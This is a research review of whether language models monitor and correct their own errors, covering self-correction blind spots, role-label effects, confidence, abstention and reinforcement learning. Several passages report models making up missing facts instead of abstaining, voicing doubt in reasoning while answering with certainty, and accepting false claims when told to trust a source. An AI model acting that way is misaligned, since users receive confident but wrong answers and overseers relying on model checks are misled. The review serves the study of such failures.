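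The researchers showed Llama and Qwen models a series of sentences about moral or immoral behavior, each labeled 0 or 1. The label came from the model's own activations along one chosen direction, but the prompt did not explain this. The model then had to predict the label for a new sentence.

Llama 3.1 8B improved with more examples. It did best with the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and worse with directions that had no obvious meaning, especially those along which the activations varied little. It fell well short of what an ideal observer could have done with the same activations. Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of what happens inside them.

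Even that conclusion may be too generous. Any careful reader could learn to predict a label that mostly tracks whether a sentence describes moral behavior, using the sentences alone. The same objection applies to another part of the study, in which models wrote new sentences to produce a given label, because a model can produce the activations associated with morality by writing about someone being kind.

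Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, removed this shortcut from the control task. They told four models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to maximize a score. The score rose when the model's activations became more positive in sentiment in one condition and more negative in another. In a third, the score was random. A model that could control its activations should have moved them in opposite directions in the first two conditions. In the main sentiment test, the activations became more positive in all three. The score had a statistically significant effect in some comparisons, but the effects were small and varied between models and datasets.

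Whether models register their own errors before anyone asks isn't settled. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) separates three reasons why a neurofeedback score might move as instructed. The model may learn from the conversation which sentences score well, choose sentences using access to its own activations, or change how it processes a sentence regardless of who wrote it. Only the last two involve control over its activations, and the researchers found that this control was limited.

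*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that directly altering models' internal states changed what the models reported, but calls this evidence preliminary. A change in a model's reports also doesn't necessarily mean that it observed its own state, because altering the activations that represent a sentence could change how the model interprets that sentence.

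These experiments all give the model a task and feedback or labeled examples, so they test prompted monitoring. They also concern qualities such as morality and sentiment. A model that can't report an arbitrary direction in its activations might still be able to tell that an answer is wrong.

### Perceiving an error and stating a verdict

Some models seem to distinguish right from wrong solutions without being able to express the difference when asked. *Can A Base LLM Verify Its Own Math?* (2026) tested this on base models, which are trained to predict text but mostly not to follow instructions. The paper started with 51 AIME problems that a small Qwen model couldn't solve at all, and the model failed when tested on whether it could tell a correct solution from a corrupted one.

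They then noticed that the corrupted solutions still ended with the correct final answer, so the test couldn't show whether a model was reading the steps before it. Using four improved tests on 11 model configurations, they separated two abilities. Perception is responding differently internally to correct and incorrect solutions, and verbalization is turning that difference into a yes or no answer.

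On two of the tests, every model showed perception on every problem. Verbalization depended on the model family. All the Qwen models could verbalize, as could the reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, but the base versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 scored close to zero. Llama 3.1 8B learned to verbalize after five minutes of training on 1,000 examples of yes-or-no verdicts, without any training aimed at perception.

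A model that fails a yes-or-no question may therefore have registered the error but be unable to express it. This would explain some failures of prompted checking, at least in base models. The finding is less informative about chatbots, which have learned to answer such questions, and about spontaneous checking, since the researchers asked for every verdict. "Perception" is also a strong word for a difference in a model's internal response to two texts, as it would be for the rise in surprisal that Cetoli measured.

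When a model does interrupt itself, it may not be responding to an internal error signal. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, pushed Llama 3.3 70B off topic by adding an unrelated concept to its activations as it wrote. Asked how to calculate a probability, for example, it began to describe body positions. Occasionally it stopped, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question, although nobody had told it to check.

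Off-topic text alone can make Llama restart its reply, so a restart does not show that the model detected interference with its activations. The researchers took the off-topic openings of replies in which the disturbed model had recovered, and gave them to an undisturbed copy as the start of its own reply. The copy restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the disturbed model in a matched comparison. Most of the time, though, the copy continued without mentioning a problem.

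## Why do models correct a user's error but not the same error in their own text?

Llama usually continued from off-topic text at the start of its own reply, but it might have objected to the same text from a user. In Self-Correction Bench, Tsui makes this comparison with wrong answers, putting each one in the user's message in one test and at the start of the model's reply in another. If a model corrects only the user's version, lack of knowledge can't explain why it left its own uncorrected.

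### One error in two places

The benchmark has three sets of problems. The simplest has 286 questions, such as which letter comes after A, and each planted answer is either off by one or the wrong choice between two numbers. For the middle set, GPT-4.1 added a mistake to each of 1,313 solutions to grade-school word problems. The hardest set has 448 solutions containing mistakes that language models actually made.

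Tsui tested 14 open-weight models without extended reasoning. When the error was in the user's message, the model wrote a new reply. When it was in the model's reply, the model continued from there. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the model reached the right final answer, which counted as a correction. Tsui then calculated what the paper calls the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (correction rate in the model's own text / correction rate in the user's text)

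Suppose a model corrects 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28.4% of the same errors in its own replies. The ratio is 28.4/80, or 0.355, so the blind spot is 1 − 0.355, or 64.5%, which is the average Tsui found. A model with a blind spot of 0% corrects errors equally often in users' messages and its own replies, and one with a blind spot of 100% never corrects its own.

The table gives the average percentage of errors that the 14 models corrected. For the last column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

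| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| Grade-school solutions with a planted mistake | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder solutions with a model's mistake | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be large even for a model that corrects few errors in either the user's text or its own. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 18% of the errors in the hardest set when they came from the user and 2% when they were in its own reply. That is a blind spot of 89%, but a difference of only 16 percentage points.

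Models differed widely in how often they corrected errors in their own replies. On the simple questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 98% of them, and Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning switched off, corrected 0.4%. Qwen corrected 25% on the hardest set, so its failures on the simple questions weren't due to difficulty. Researchers can't write the start of a reply for most commercial models, but they could for Claude Sonnet 4. It corrected 99.7% of the errors on the simple questions when they came from the user and 43% when they were in its own reply.

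However, the error's position in the conversation changes along with the role label. When the error is in the user's message, the model has to write a reply, and the user's question prompts it to work out an answer, whereas after an error at the end of its own reply, it can just stop. In Tsui's illustration, the model ends its turn right after "The answer is 3." A model can also get credit for correcting the user by solving the problem from scratch, even if it didn't notice the user's error. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the role label from that of position, so some of the blind spot may reflect that the model had already finished.

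### Correction words and where models learn them

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. On the simple questions, models then did slightly better on their own errors than on the user's. They could evidently correct most of their own errors, but usually didn't start correcting them without the added word.

"Wait" both keeps the model from stopping and suggests that something is wrong. The suggestion seems to matter, because on the grade-school problems models corrected 80% of their errors after "Wait" but only 61% after "But" and 60% after "However", which also made them continue. A neutral word such as "So" would better test how much of the effect comes from continuing alone. Self-Correction Bench contains only wrong answers, so it can't measure how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a right one.

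To explain why models rarely write such words unprompted, Tsui counted seven of them, including "Wait", "But", "No" and "Hmm", in training examples. In five datasets for instruction-tuned models, the median example had none, and 95% of examples had at most one. In two large datasets of text from reasoning models, the median examples had 30 and 170. Some of the difference is due to length, because reasoning models write much longer texts. Words like "But" and "No" also have many uses besides correcting an error.

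Tsui's explanation is still plausible. People who write example answers normally fix their mistakes before anyone sees them, and people who rate answers prefer polished ones. As a result, the training data rarely includes text in which a writer makes a mistake and then corrects it.

A training experiment provides stronger evidence. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples didn't involve mathematics, so the model can't have improved mainly by learning more mathematics.

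| Problems | User's errors corrected, before → after | Own errors corrected, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 80% → 68% | 14% → 62% |
| Grade-school solutions | 65% → 56% | 2% → 36% |
| Harder solutions | 18% → 30% | 2% → 23% |

The 76.0% slightly overstates the benefit of the training, because on two of the three sets the model also became worse at correcting the user, which lowers the blind-spot ratio. If it had still corrected 65% of users' errors in the grade-school solutions, its blind spot there would have been 44% instead of 35%. This doesn't affect the large gains in the last column. Tsui attributes a large share of the improvement to the corrections in the training examples, but the examples also showed the model how to work through a problem at length, which may also have helped.

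Reasoning models, whose training produces many such corrections, had small or negative blind spots. Adding "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3's correction rate for its own text from 57% to 90%, close to the 91% of its reasoning counterpart, R1. Training on reasoning doesn't always remove the blind spot, though. A version of Llama 8B trained on 600,000 pieces of reasoning from R1 corrected 91% of the user's errors on the simple questions but only 46% of its own.

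### A direction in the activations

Tsui also looked for the difference between the two conditions inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each problem, Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of the error, once in the model's reply and once in the user's message. The average difference between them gives a direction, d:

d = average of (activations in the model's reply − activations in the user's message)

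Subtracting a multiple of d while the model processes an error in its own reply should make the activations more like those for a user's error. Tsui did this at a single token and layer. On the grade-school problems, subtracting three times d raised Llama's correction rate from 1.9% to 25.8%, while subtracting a random vector of the same size left it at 1.9%. Llama corrected 65.2% of these errors when the user made them, so subtracting d closed a little over a third of the gap. In Qwen, the same subtraction raised the rate from 19% to 31%, compared with 90% for the user's errors.

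The direction came from the grade-school problems but also worked on Llama's other two sets, so it isn't specific to one kind of mathematics. It affects whether these two models correct themselves, but it is less clear what it represents. With the strongest push, Llama occasionally wrote the tag that opens a new reply before making its correction. The direction could therefore represent that the user wrote the text, or just that it is time to respond.

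Adding "Wait" greatly increased corrections but moved the activations along this direction by less than a tenth of d on average, so it apparently works in another way. Tsui suspects that models learned from their original training text that, after such words, writers tend to reconsider what they have written.

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) proposes a mathematical theory of the blind spot, based on how an error's influence passes through a model's attention from one step to the next. The theory is meant to explain why generating a token suppresses a model's ability to detect an error in it. But in Tsui's main tests, Tsui inserted the errors and the models did not generate them, so generating a token can't be necessary for the blind spot.

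### Errors that models make themselves

Planting errors lets researchers test a model on the same mistake in its own text and in a user's message, but planted mistakes may be unusually easy for the model to correct. Tsui therefore also took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own errors in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the problem set.

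Qwen2.5 7B corrected 90% of the mistakes planted in grade-school solutions when they came from the user, but only 6% of 172 mathematical errors of its own. Some of its own errors were on harder, olympiad-level problems, but excluding the two hardest sources raised the rate only to 12.5%.

This difference isn't surprising, because Qwen's own mistakes come from problems it tends to get wrong, while GPT-4.1 chose the planted mistakes without regard to which problems are hard for Qwen. Any knowledge Qwen lacks will still be missing when the error comes from a user.

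Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. The models might have caught more if told to check. But they may have reached some of the right answers only because they had a second attempt at the problem. To find out how many, Tsui would need to ask the same questions again without showing the wrong answers. For these small models, at least, the blind spot accounts for only a small part of the errors they leave uncorrected. There is no equivalent figure for larger models.

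### Moving a claim between role labels

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) studied errors partway through a longer task. They inserted a false claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", into a model's own reasoning and let it continue for two turns. They kept only the tasks in which the model hadn't corrected the claim. Then they told the model to audit its reasoning, identify any wrong intermediate result and correct it.

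In the baseline condition, they added nothing else. In the others, they also repeated the false claim verbatim under a different role label, either in a user's message, as the output of a calculator, or in a system message inside a "memory" tag. A language model judged whether the reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The table shows the percentage of replies that did, for some of the 12 combinations of model and task.

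| Model and task | Own reasoning only | Repeated by the user | Repeated by the calculator | Repeated in "memory" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17 | 43 | 43 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0 | 60 | 3 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic puzzles | 0 | 93 | 27 | 77 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40 | 90 | 87 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 77 | 93 | 80 | 93 |

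In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one label produced a statistically significant increase, and the best label raised the rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. The other two combinations already had high baseline rates. DeepSeek-R1, tested separately, identified the error in all 57 trials, whatever the label. But Qwen3-30B, another reasoning model, improved from 53% to 83% with the "memory" tag.

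All of this is prompted self-monitoring, because even the baseline included the instruction to audit. The results suggest that models told to check their reasoning often don't single out the false claim in it, but they don't show whether a new label would make a model object without being asked. The size of the effect also depends on how the instruction is worded. When Chen and colleagues tried five versions with Qwen2.5-72B, the "memory" tag added between 7 and 53 points, with an average of 31. The main experiments used the version with the largest gain.

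Repeating the false claim also singles it out from the rest of the model's reasoning, which makes the error easier to locate. The researchers tested this with further versions of the arithmetic task on Qwen2.5-72B.

| How the claim appeared again | Replies that identified it as wrong |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 17% |
| In the model's own reasoning | 23% |
| In brackets, with no role label | 33% |
| After "NOTE:", with no role label | 37% |
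| In a plain tag, with no role label | 40% |
| In a system message, with a meaningless tag | 30% |
| In a system message, tagged "note" | 50% |
| In a system message, tagged "context" or "reference" | 53% |
| In a system message, tagged "retrieved" | 63% |
| In a system message, tagged "memory" | 70% |

Repeating the claim isn't enough by itself. A second copy in the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only two tasks out of 30, which could easily be chance. Setting the claim apart from the surrounding text seems to help more.

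But the role label alone doesn't explain the rest. A system message with a meaningless tag did no better than brackets with no role, and replacing that tag with "memory" added 40 points. Nobody tested the "memory" tag without the system label, so the tag may work only with that label. Chen and colleagues attribute failures to self-correct largely to role labels, but in this model the words around the claim matter at least as much.

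Their more specific explanation is that models lack addressability, a way to treat a statement in their own reasoning as a separate thing to reject. A model can write "the memory says X" and then disagree, but it has had little practice doing the same with a line of its own reasoning. General warnings worked badly, which fits this explanation. When a warning that earlier thoughts might contain errors replaced the audit instruction, Qwen identified the false claim in 3% of replies. But the explanation remains untested inside the model. A probe on the final layer predicted which claims Qwen would reject no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

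### Corrected in silence

Identifying the error more often did not lead to more right answers. The researchers also scored final answers for two models on the arithmetic tasks:

| Model and condition | Identified the false claim | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, own reasoning only | 17% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, "memory" | 70% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, own reasoning only | 0% | 70% |
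| Llama 3.3 70B, calculator | 3% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, "memory" | 87% | 57% |

None of the changes in final accuracy was statistically significant, but 30 tasks may be too few to detect a sizable gain or loss. In the baseline, the models often worked out the right value again and carried on without mentioning the wrong one. Similarly, students in the eye-movement experiment corrected nearly all their wrong glances but noticed fewer than half. A silent correction may be enough for someone who needs only the answer, but in a long project, another person or program might reuse the false value left in the reasoning.

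The audit instruction probably explains much of the difference between this finding and Tsui's results, in which moving an error to the user's message greatly increased the share of right final answers. The instruction prompted Chen and colleagues' models to keep working in every condition, whereas Tsui's models could stop after an error in their own reply. If this explanation is right, the instruction had much the same effect as "Wait".

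Another experiment by Chen and colleagues agrees better with Tsui's. On arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-72B had already solved correctly, the model adopted a false claim as its final answer about 83% of the time when the claim appeared in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when the claim appeared under another label. So the label can affect the model's answer as well as what it reports. But a different label doesn't guarantee that the model will check the claim. When the researchers told Qwen to treat the memory as true and not verify it, the 3.3% rose to 70%. This matters for systems that pass one model's output to another for checking, because the second model may accept the output if it is told to trust the source.

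### People judging their own work

People, too, can be more critical of an argument when they think someone else made it. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) gave people five logic problems and asked them to explain each answer. The participants then saw each problem again, with an answer and explanation supposedly from another person, and could change their minds. On one problem, the answer and explanation were really the participant's own, and the researchers told the participant that they had first given a different answer.

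Among participants who didn't notice the trick, 56% rejected their own argument in the first experiment and 58% in the second. They weren't just being contrary, because they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones:

| | Own argument for a wrong answer | Own argument for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected in experiment 1 | 66% | 41% |
| Rejected in experiment 2 | 69% | 43% |

The second experiment also shows how critical the same people were when they knew the answer was theirs. They gave a quick answer, then had to justify it and could change it. On the problem later used for the trick, they changed 20% of their wrong answers and 24% of their right ones. If we count both changing an answer and rejecting an argument as flagging an error, then when the argument seemed to be someone else's, people were better at telling good arguments from bad (d′ rose from about −0.1 to 0.7)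 and more willing to find fault (c fell from about 0.8 to −0.2). These estimates come from only 86 people.

Believing that someone else made the argument may not fully explain the effect. Trouche and colleagues told participants who had answered wrongly that they had given the right answer, so participants could reject their bad argument simply by keeping the answer attributed to them. Seeing the right answer may also have helped them recognize it. Trouche and colleagues explain the effect by disagreement: people examine an argument more carefully when they disagree with its conclusion, and they normally agree with their own conclusions.

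About half of the participants later said they had noticed the trick, and the main results exclude them. These participants had also done better on the logic problems, so Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a magazine article about the experiments, suggests that some of the remaining participants may not have been paying much attention. Inattention could explain why they failed to recognize their own arguments, but not why they became better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

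When people proofread, how well they know a text seems to matter more than whether they wrote it. Students in one experiment spent 30 minutes writing an essay and proofread it 20 minutes later, looking for errors such as "student like" in place of "student life". They found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar essays by other students. But reading an error-free version of someone else's essay first helped them find errors in it. After a second experiment with a gap of two weeks, the researchers concluded that people probably struggle to proofread their own essays because they know them extremely well, not because they wrote them.

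Extreme familiarity can't explain the blind spot for planted errors, because the models had never produced those errors before and identical ones appeared in the user's message. The proofreading result more closely parallels models' own errors. A writer who knows what a sentence should say may read the intended word instead of the one on the page. Similarly, a model that has learned a false fact may be just as likely to miss the error when a user states it.

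## Do models act on their own confidence?

A model that has learned a false fact may have no doubt to act on, but a model can also state a well-founded doubt and then ignore it. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in half of its answers and 50% in the other half, and is right exactly that often, so its calibration is perfect. If it gives the user every answer anyway, 30% of them are wrong, the same as if it had never rated its confidence. If it held back the answers it rated at 50%, only 10% of the rest would be wrong.

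### Choosing which answers to give

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, measured this kind of control separately from monitoring. They compared forced report, in which people must answer every question even if they have to guess, with free report, in which people choose which answers to volunteer. They assume that a person finds the best answer they can, judges the probability that it is right, P(a), and volunteers it if

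P(a) ≥ P(rc)

P(rc) is the response criterion, the lowest probability at which the person will answer. The outcome depends on memory and on monitoring, which is how well P(a) separates right answers from wrong ones. It also depends on two aspects of control: how closely the choice to answer follows P(a), and where the person sets P(rc). A witness with a poor memory can still give completely accurate testimony if she reports only the few details she is rightly sure of.

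In their first experiment, 71 students answered 60 general-knowledge questions, such as who the first emperor of Rome was, and rated the probability, P(a), that each answer was right. They then took the same test again but could skip questions. One group won a shekel for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer. The other group won the same amount but lost ten shekels for each wrong answer, so their expected gain from answering was P(a) − 10 × (1 − P(a)), which is positive only if P(a) is above 91%. For the first group, the break-even point was 50%.

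When students had to write an answer to every question, 47% of their answers were right. When they could skip questions, 76% of the answers they gave were right if the penalty for a wrong answer was small, and 88% if it was large. But they also held back some right answers, so they correctly answered only about 38% of all the questions.

The students' choices followed their confidence almost perfectly. The rank correlation between confidence and volunteering an answer was 0.97, whereas the correlation between confidence and being right was 0.87. For students who took a multiple-choice version, the figures were 0.93 and 0.68. Their control was better than their monitoring. Koriat and Goldsmith suggest that people relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified because they had no better guide.

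*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used a similar two-stage test on language models. It first measured the models' confidence in their answers, using token probabilities and self-reports, and then presented the same questions with the option to abstain. The paper reports that confidence causally influenced the choice to abstain, so models do sometimes act on their confidence. But the researchers offered the models that option, as Koriat and Goldsmith did with their students.

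### Keeping, betting and delegating

Cacioli based the Metacognitive Monitoring Battery on free report, so models choose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score, 39 points, but its lead depends on very few errors. The score is an average over five tasks. On one of them, the gap in withdrawal rates was 93 points, but Claude got only about two of the 88 questions wrong. Without that task, its average would be 26.

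The battery's sample questions also attach no reward or penalty to keeping an answer. A student who loses nothing by guessing should answer everything, and the models that kept nearly all their answers may have done so for the same reason. Their behavior could therefore reflect a low criterion for keeping an answer rather than an inability to use their confidence.

A sixth task did state the stakes. Models first chose whether to answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli takes as a sign that they monitor their answers afterward but don't regulate their behavior beforehand. But Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit, so answering directly was usually the best choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for hints on 14% of the questions and earned 80%. Harder questions would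 better test whether the stronger models know when to ask for help.

Some failures in the battery were failures of monitoring rather than control. On six questions designed to mislead, 17 of the 20 models got every one wrong, kept every answer and bet that each was right.

A model may say it would keep an answer only because confident replies are common in its training text. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids relying on such statements by adapting methods from research on animals. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question itself or passes it to a teammate, and tries to get the team as many correct answers as possible. It has seen how well the teammate did in an earlier round. A model that can use its confidence should answer the questions it knows and delegate the others.

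Across 17 models and four sets of questions, delegation had a correlation of at most 0.3 with the model's own ability to answer, after adjusting for visible features such as topic and length. Poor monitoring partly explains this weak correlation, because even the models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75. When Ackerman compared delegation with the uncertainty in those probabilities instead of with correctness, the highest correlation was almost 0.5, so the models did use their confidence, but only weakly.

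They also used misleading cues. Several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Others rarely delegated even when the teammate had a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

Ackerman's second game tested whether models could anticipate their own answers. A model was told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, but wasn't shown that answer, and had to give a different one. To avoid repeating itself, it needed some idea of what it would normally say. The best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Newer models generally did better at both games, but all the models tested date from 2024 and 2025.

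*MetaLoop* (Petrova, Burden and Wynne) compared 12 models with 460 people on the same seven tasks. Most of the models gave useful estimates of their confidence, but only one combined good calibration with sensible bets. People also failed to act on what they knew, but they were too afraid of losses, whereas models were overconfident. A loss-averse person might refuse an even bet on an answer that is 60% likely to be right, while an overconfident model might accept one on an answer that is 40% likely to be right. People had a clear advantage only in noticing when a question needed clarification. The summary published ahead of the full paper gives no scores, so the size of these differences is unclear.

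People also act on doubt by adjusting how precise their answers are (Goldsmith and Koriat, 2008), which a choice between keeping and withdrawing an answer can't capture. Someone unsure whether a bridge opened in 1856 can say "in the 1850s".

### Confidence and effort

A model can also act on low confidence by working harder. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* tested this in nine models on 100 problems, including text, code and images. Each model rated its confidence before solving a problem and again after answering. For each rating, the researchers compared the 30 problems with the lowest confidence, the 40 in the middle and the 30 with the highest.

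Accuracy generally rose with confidence, especially when models rated their confidence after answering. For OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, that later rating separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.87, although it was poorly calibrated. The relationship between confidence and reasoning length varied by model. Claude models often wrote less reasoning when they were confident, while several open-weight models wrote more.

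This is weaker evidence of poor control than it may seem. A rating made after the answer can't have guided the reasoning that came before it, so only the first rating is a fair test. Even for that rating, more effort isn't always the right response to doubt. A student with no idea how to start a problem may do better to move on, while one who knows the method may need two pages to carry it out. A program that used the ratings to decide when to retry raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy, which is the best evidence that the models wasted useful information.

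The ratings were a better guide to which problems were hard than to which attempts had gone wrong. Claude's ratings varied 5.6 times as much between problems as between attempts at the same problem. A model might therefore correctly report low confidence on a hard problem but give nearly the same rating to right and wrong solutions to it.

### Confidence stated at every step

A model that rates its confidence after each step could in principle catch an error before building on it. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ*, tested this in four open-weight models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. The models worked through grade-school and harder mathematics problems step by step. After each step, they stated their confidence in that step and their confidence that everything so far was right.

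Theron started with 15,200 attempts and kept only the problems that a model solved on some attempts but not others, so that an error would not simply mean the problem was beyond the model's ability. This left 2,017 attempts with an error. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the first wrong step in each. It was fairly reliable, finding the exact step in 85 of 100 flawed solutions whose errors were already known.

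The table shows the models' confidence that everything so far was right. The AUROC measures how well this confidence separated steps before any error from steps at or after the first error.

| Model | At the first error | In error-free solutions | AUROC | First errors where confidence fell by at least 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.1% | 95.5% | 0.537 | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 99.3% | 0.561 | 8.7% |
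| Mistral 7B | 99.2% | 99.8% | 0.525 | 0.8% |
| Phi-4 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.500 | 0% |

These AUROCs are close to chance. They compare only steps at the same position, because later steps are more likely to follow an error. Without that restriction, step number alone gave an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74, so it detected errors better than the models' confidence did.

The models' two ratings were almost identical, although confidence in a whole solution should fall as the number of steps grows. If each of five steps has a 95% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are right, the chance that all five are right is 77%.

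Theron then tested whether the models would respond to doubt inserted by the experimenter. Theron cut solutions off just after the first error, replaced the model's confidence ratings with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. Theron also did this partway through error-free solutions. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model | After an error, 95% inserted | After an error, 10% inserted | After a sound step, 95% inserted | After a sound step, 10% inserted |
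|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.2 | 27.5 | 92.6 | 89.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7 | 8.4 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Phi-4 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 93.8 | 75.7 |

Inserting doubt after an error raised the share of right answers by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. The two conditions differed only in the number, so the models must have responded to it. Phi-4's large gain is less certain because it rests on only 25 partial solutions.

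The models corrected themselves even more often when instructed to re-examine earlier steps if their confidence in the solution fell below 50%. Inserting a confidence of 10% then led to the right answer in 38% of Qwen's continuations, 33% of Llama's and 39% of Phi-4's, but only 9% of Mistral's. With the same instruction, doubt also did more harm to Llama after sound steps, lowering its share of right answers from 76.2% to 53.4%.

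With this instruction, Llama used words of reconsideration, such as "wait" or "mistake", in 92% of continuations after an error and 92% after a sound step. For Phi-4, both figures were 84%. The models acted on the number they were given, whether or not there was anything to correct. In Nelson and Narens's terms, control worked without monitoring, the opposite of a model that detects its uncertainty but doesn't act on it.

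An outside checker could supply the doubt, but it would have to be accurate enough. If a share π of its warnings fall on real errors, the average change in accuracy is

π × gain after errors − (1 − π) × loss after sound steps

Without the extra instruction, Llama gains 10.2 points from a correct warning and loses 13.0 from a false one, so warnings help only if more than 56% of them are correct. Warnings based on drops in Llama's own confidence wouldn't meet that standard. Its confidence fell by at least 10 points at 8.7% of first errors, but also at 4.1% of comparable sound steps. If a solution has five sound steps before its first error, only about 30% of those drops would occur at the error.

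These results suggest that models don't always catch errors when asked. The instructions required a judgment after every step, and the models still missed nearly all their errors. One reason may be that a model can respond to "state your confidence" by writing a number such as 95% without checking anything, whereas "check this step for errors" explicitly tells it to look for mistakes.

Theron leaves three explanations open. A model that has just written a step may tend to treat it as right, it may be unable to judge the step at all, or it may have some internal signal of doubt that doesn't affect the percentage it states. The signal that Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma's activations makes the last explanation plausible, but Gemma was reading finished answers to trivia questions. A useful test, which Theron didn't run, would be to show each model its own partial solution in a new prompt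 and ask whether the last step is right. If the model could then spot the error, the problem would be timing or format rather than ability. The four models are also small, and none is a reasoning model, so larger models that write long reasoning might do better.

### Doubt in the reasoning, certainty in the answer

Reasoning models express doubt as they work, but that doubt doesn't always affect their answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that they shouldn't answer definitively. In one, a user says their dog was prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give her, but doesn't say what she weighs. A good reply would ask for the dog's weight or explain how to calculate the dose.

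The researchers compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, the subjects of much of their training. They often made up the missing information. Giving one of them more room to reason made it more accurate on answerable questions but no better at abstaining on unanswerable ones.

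The models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested expressed more uncertainty in their reasoning than in their answers. This looks like monitoring without control, but some of the doubt was indiscriminate. When the researchers counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, the models also appeared to abstain on more of the answerable questions, especially s1, which had been trained to write "Wait" and criticize its own work. The models also had to answer after 4,000 tokens of reasoning, which may have cut some doubts short.

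*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. This is further evidence that the problem lies partly in control.

In AbstentionBench, a system message describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models, without making them much more likely to abstain when they should have answered. This suggests that, on the questions where the message helped, the models could already recognize that a question was unanswerable but didn't act on this until told to, much like children with a production deficiency. That is a milder conclusion than the one Kirichenko and colleagues draw, which is that models have a fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

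Training may explain why reasoning models abstain less. In a separate series of models, abstention improved during most stages of training but fell after the final stage, which used reinforcement learning to reward answers that a program could verify as right. Similarly, *I-CALM* (2026) points out that tests that mark each answer only as right or wrong reward guessing, because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, the best response criterion under that scoring is zero, so even a perfectly calibrated model would score highest by answering everything.

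## Can training make checking a habit?

Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers encourages guessing, but it can also encourage checking. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and a program scores the final answers. Training then raises the probability of whatever the model wrote in the attempts that scored above average. If those attempts contain more rechecking than the others, rechecking becomes more common, even though no instruction mentions it.

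Suppose a model's first answer is right 60% of the time, and a recheck fixes 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. Attempts with a recheck then end in a right answer 69% of the time, compared with 60% for the others, so training favors rechecking. In general, a recheck raises the average reward if

(1 − p) × f > p × s

Here p is the share of first answers that are right, f is the share of wrong answers that the recheck fixes, and s is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. With the rates above, rechecking no longer improves accuracy once more than 86% of first answers are right. Training that rewards checking also improves first answers, so it can remove the reason to check.

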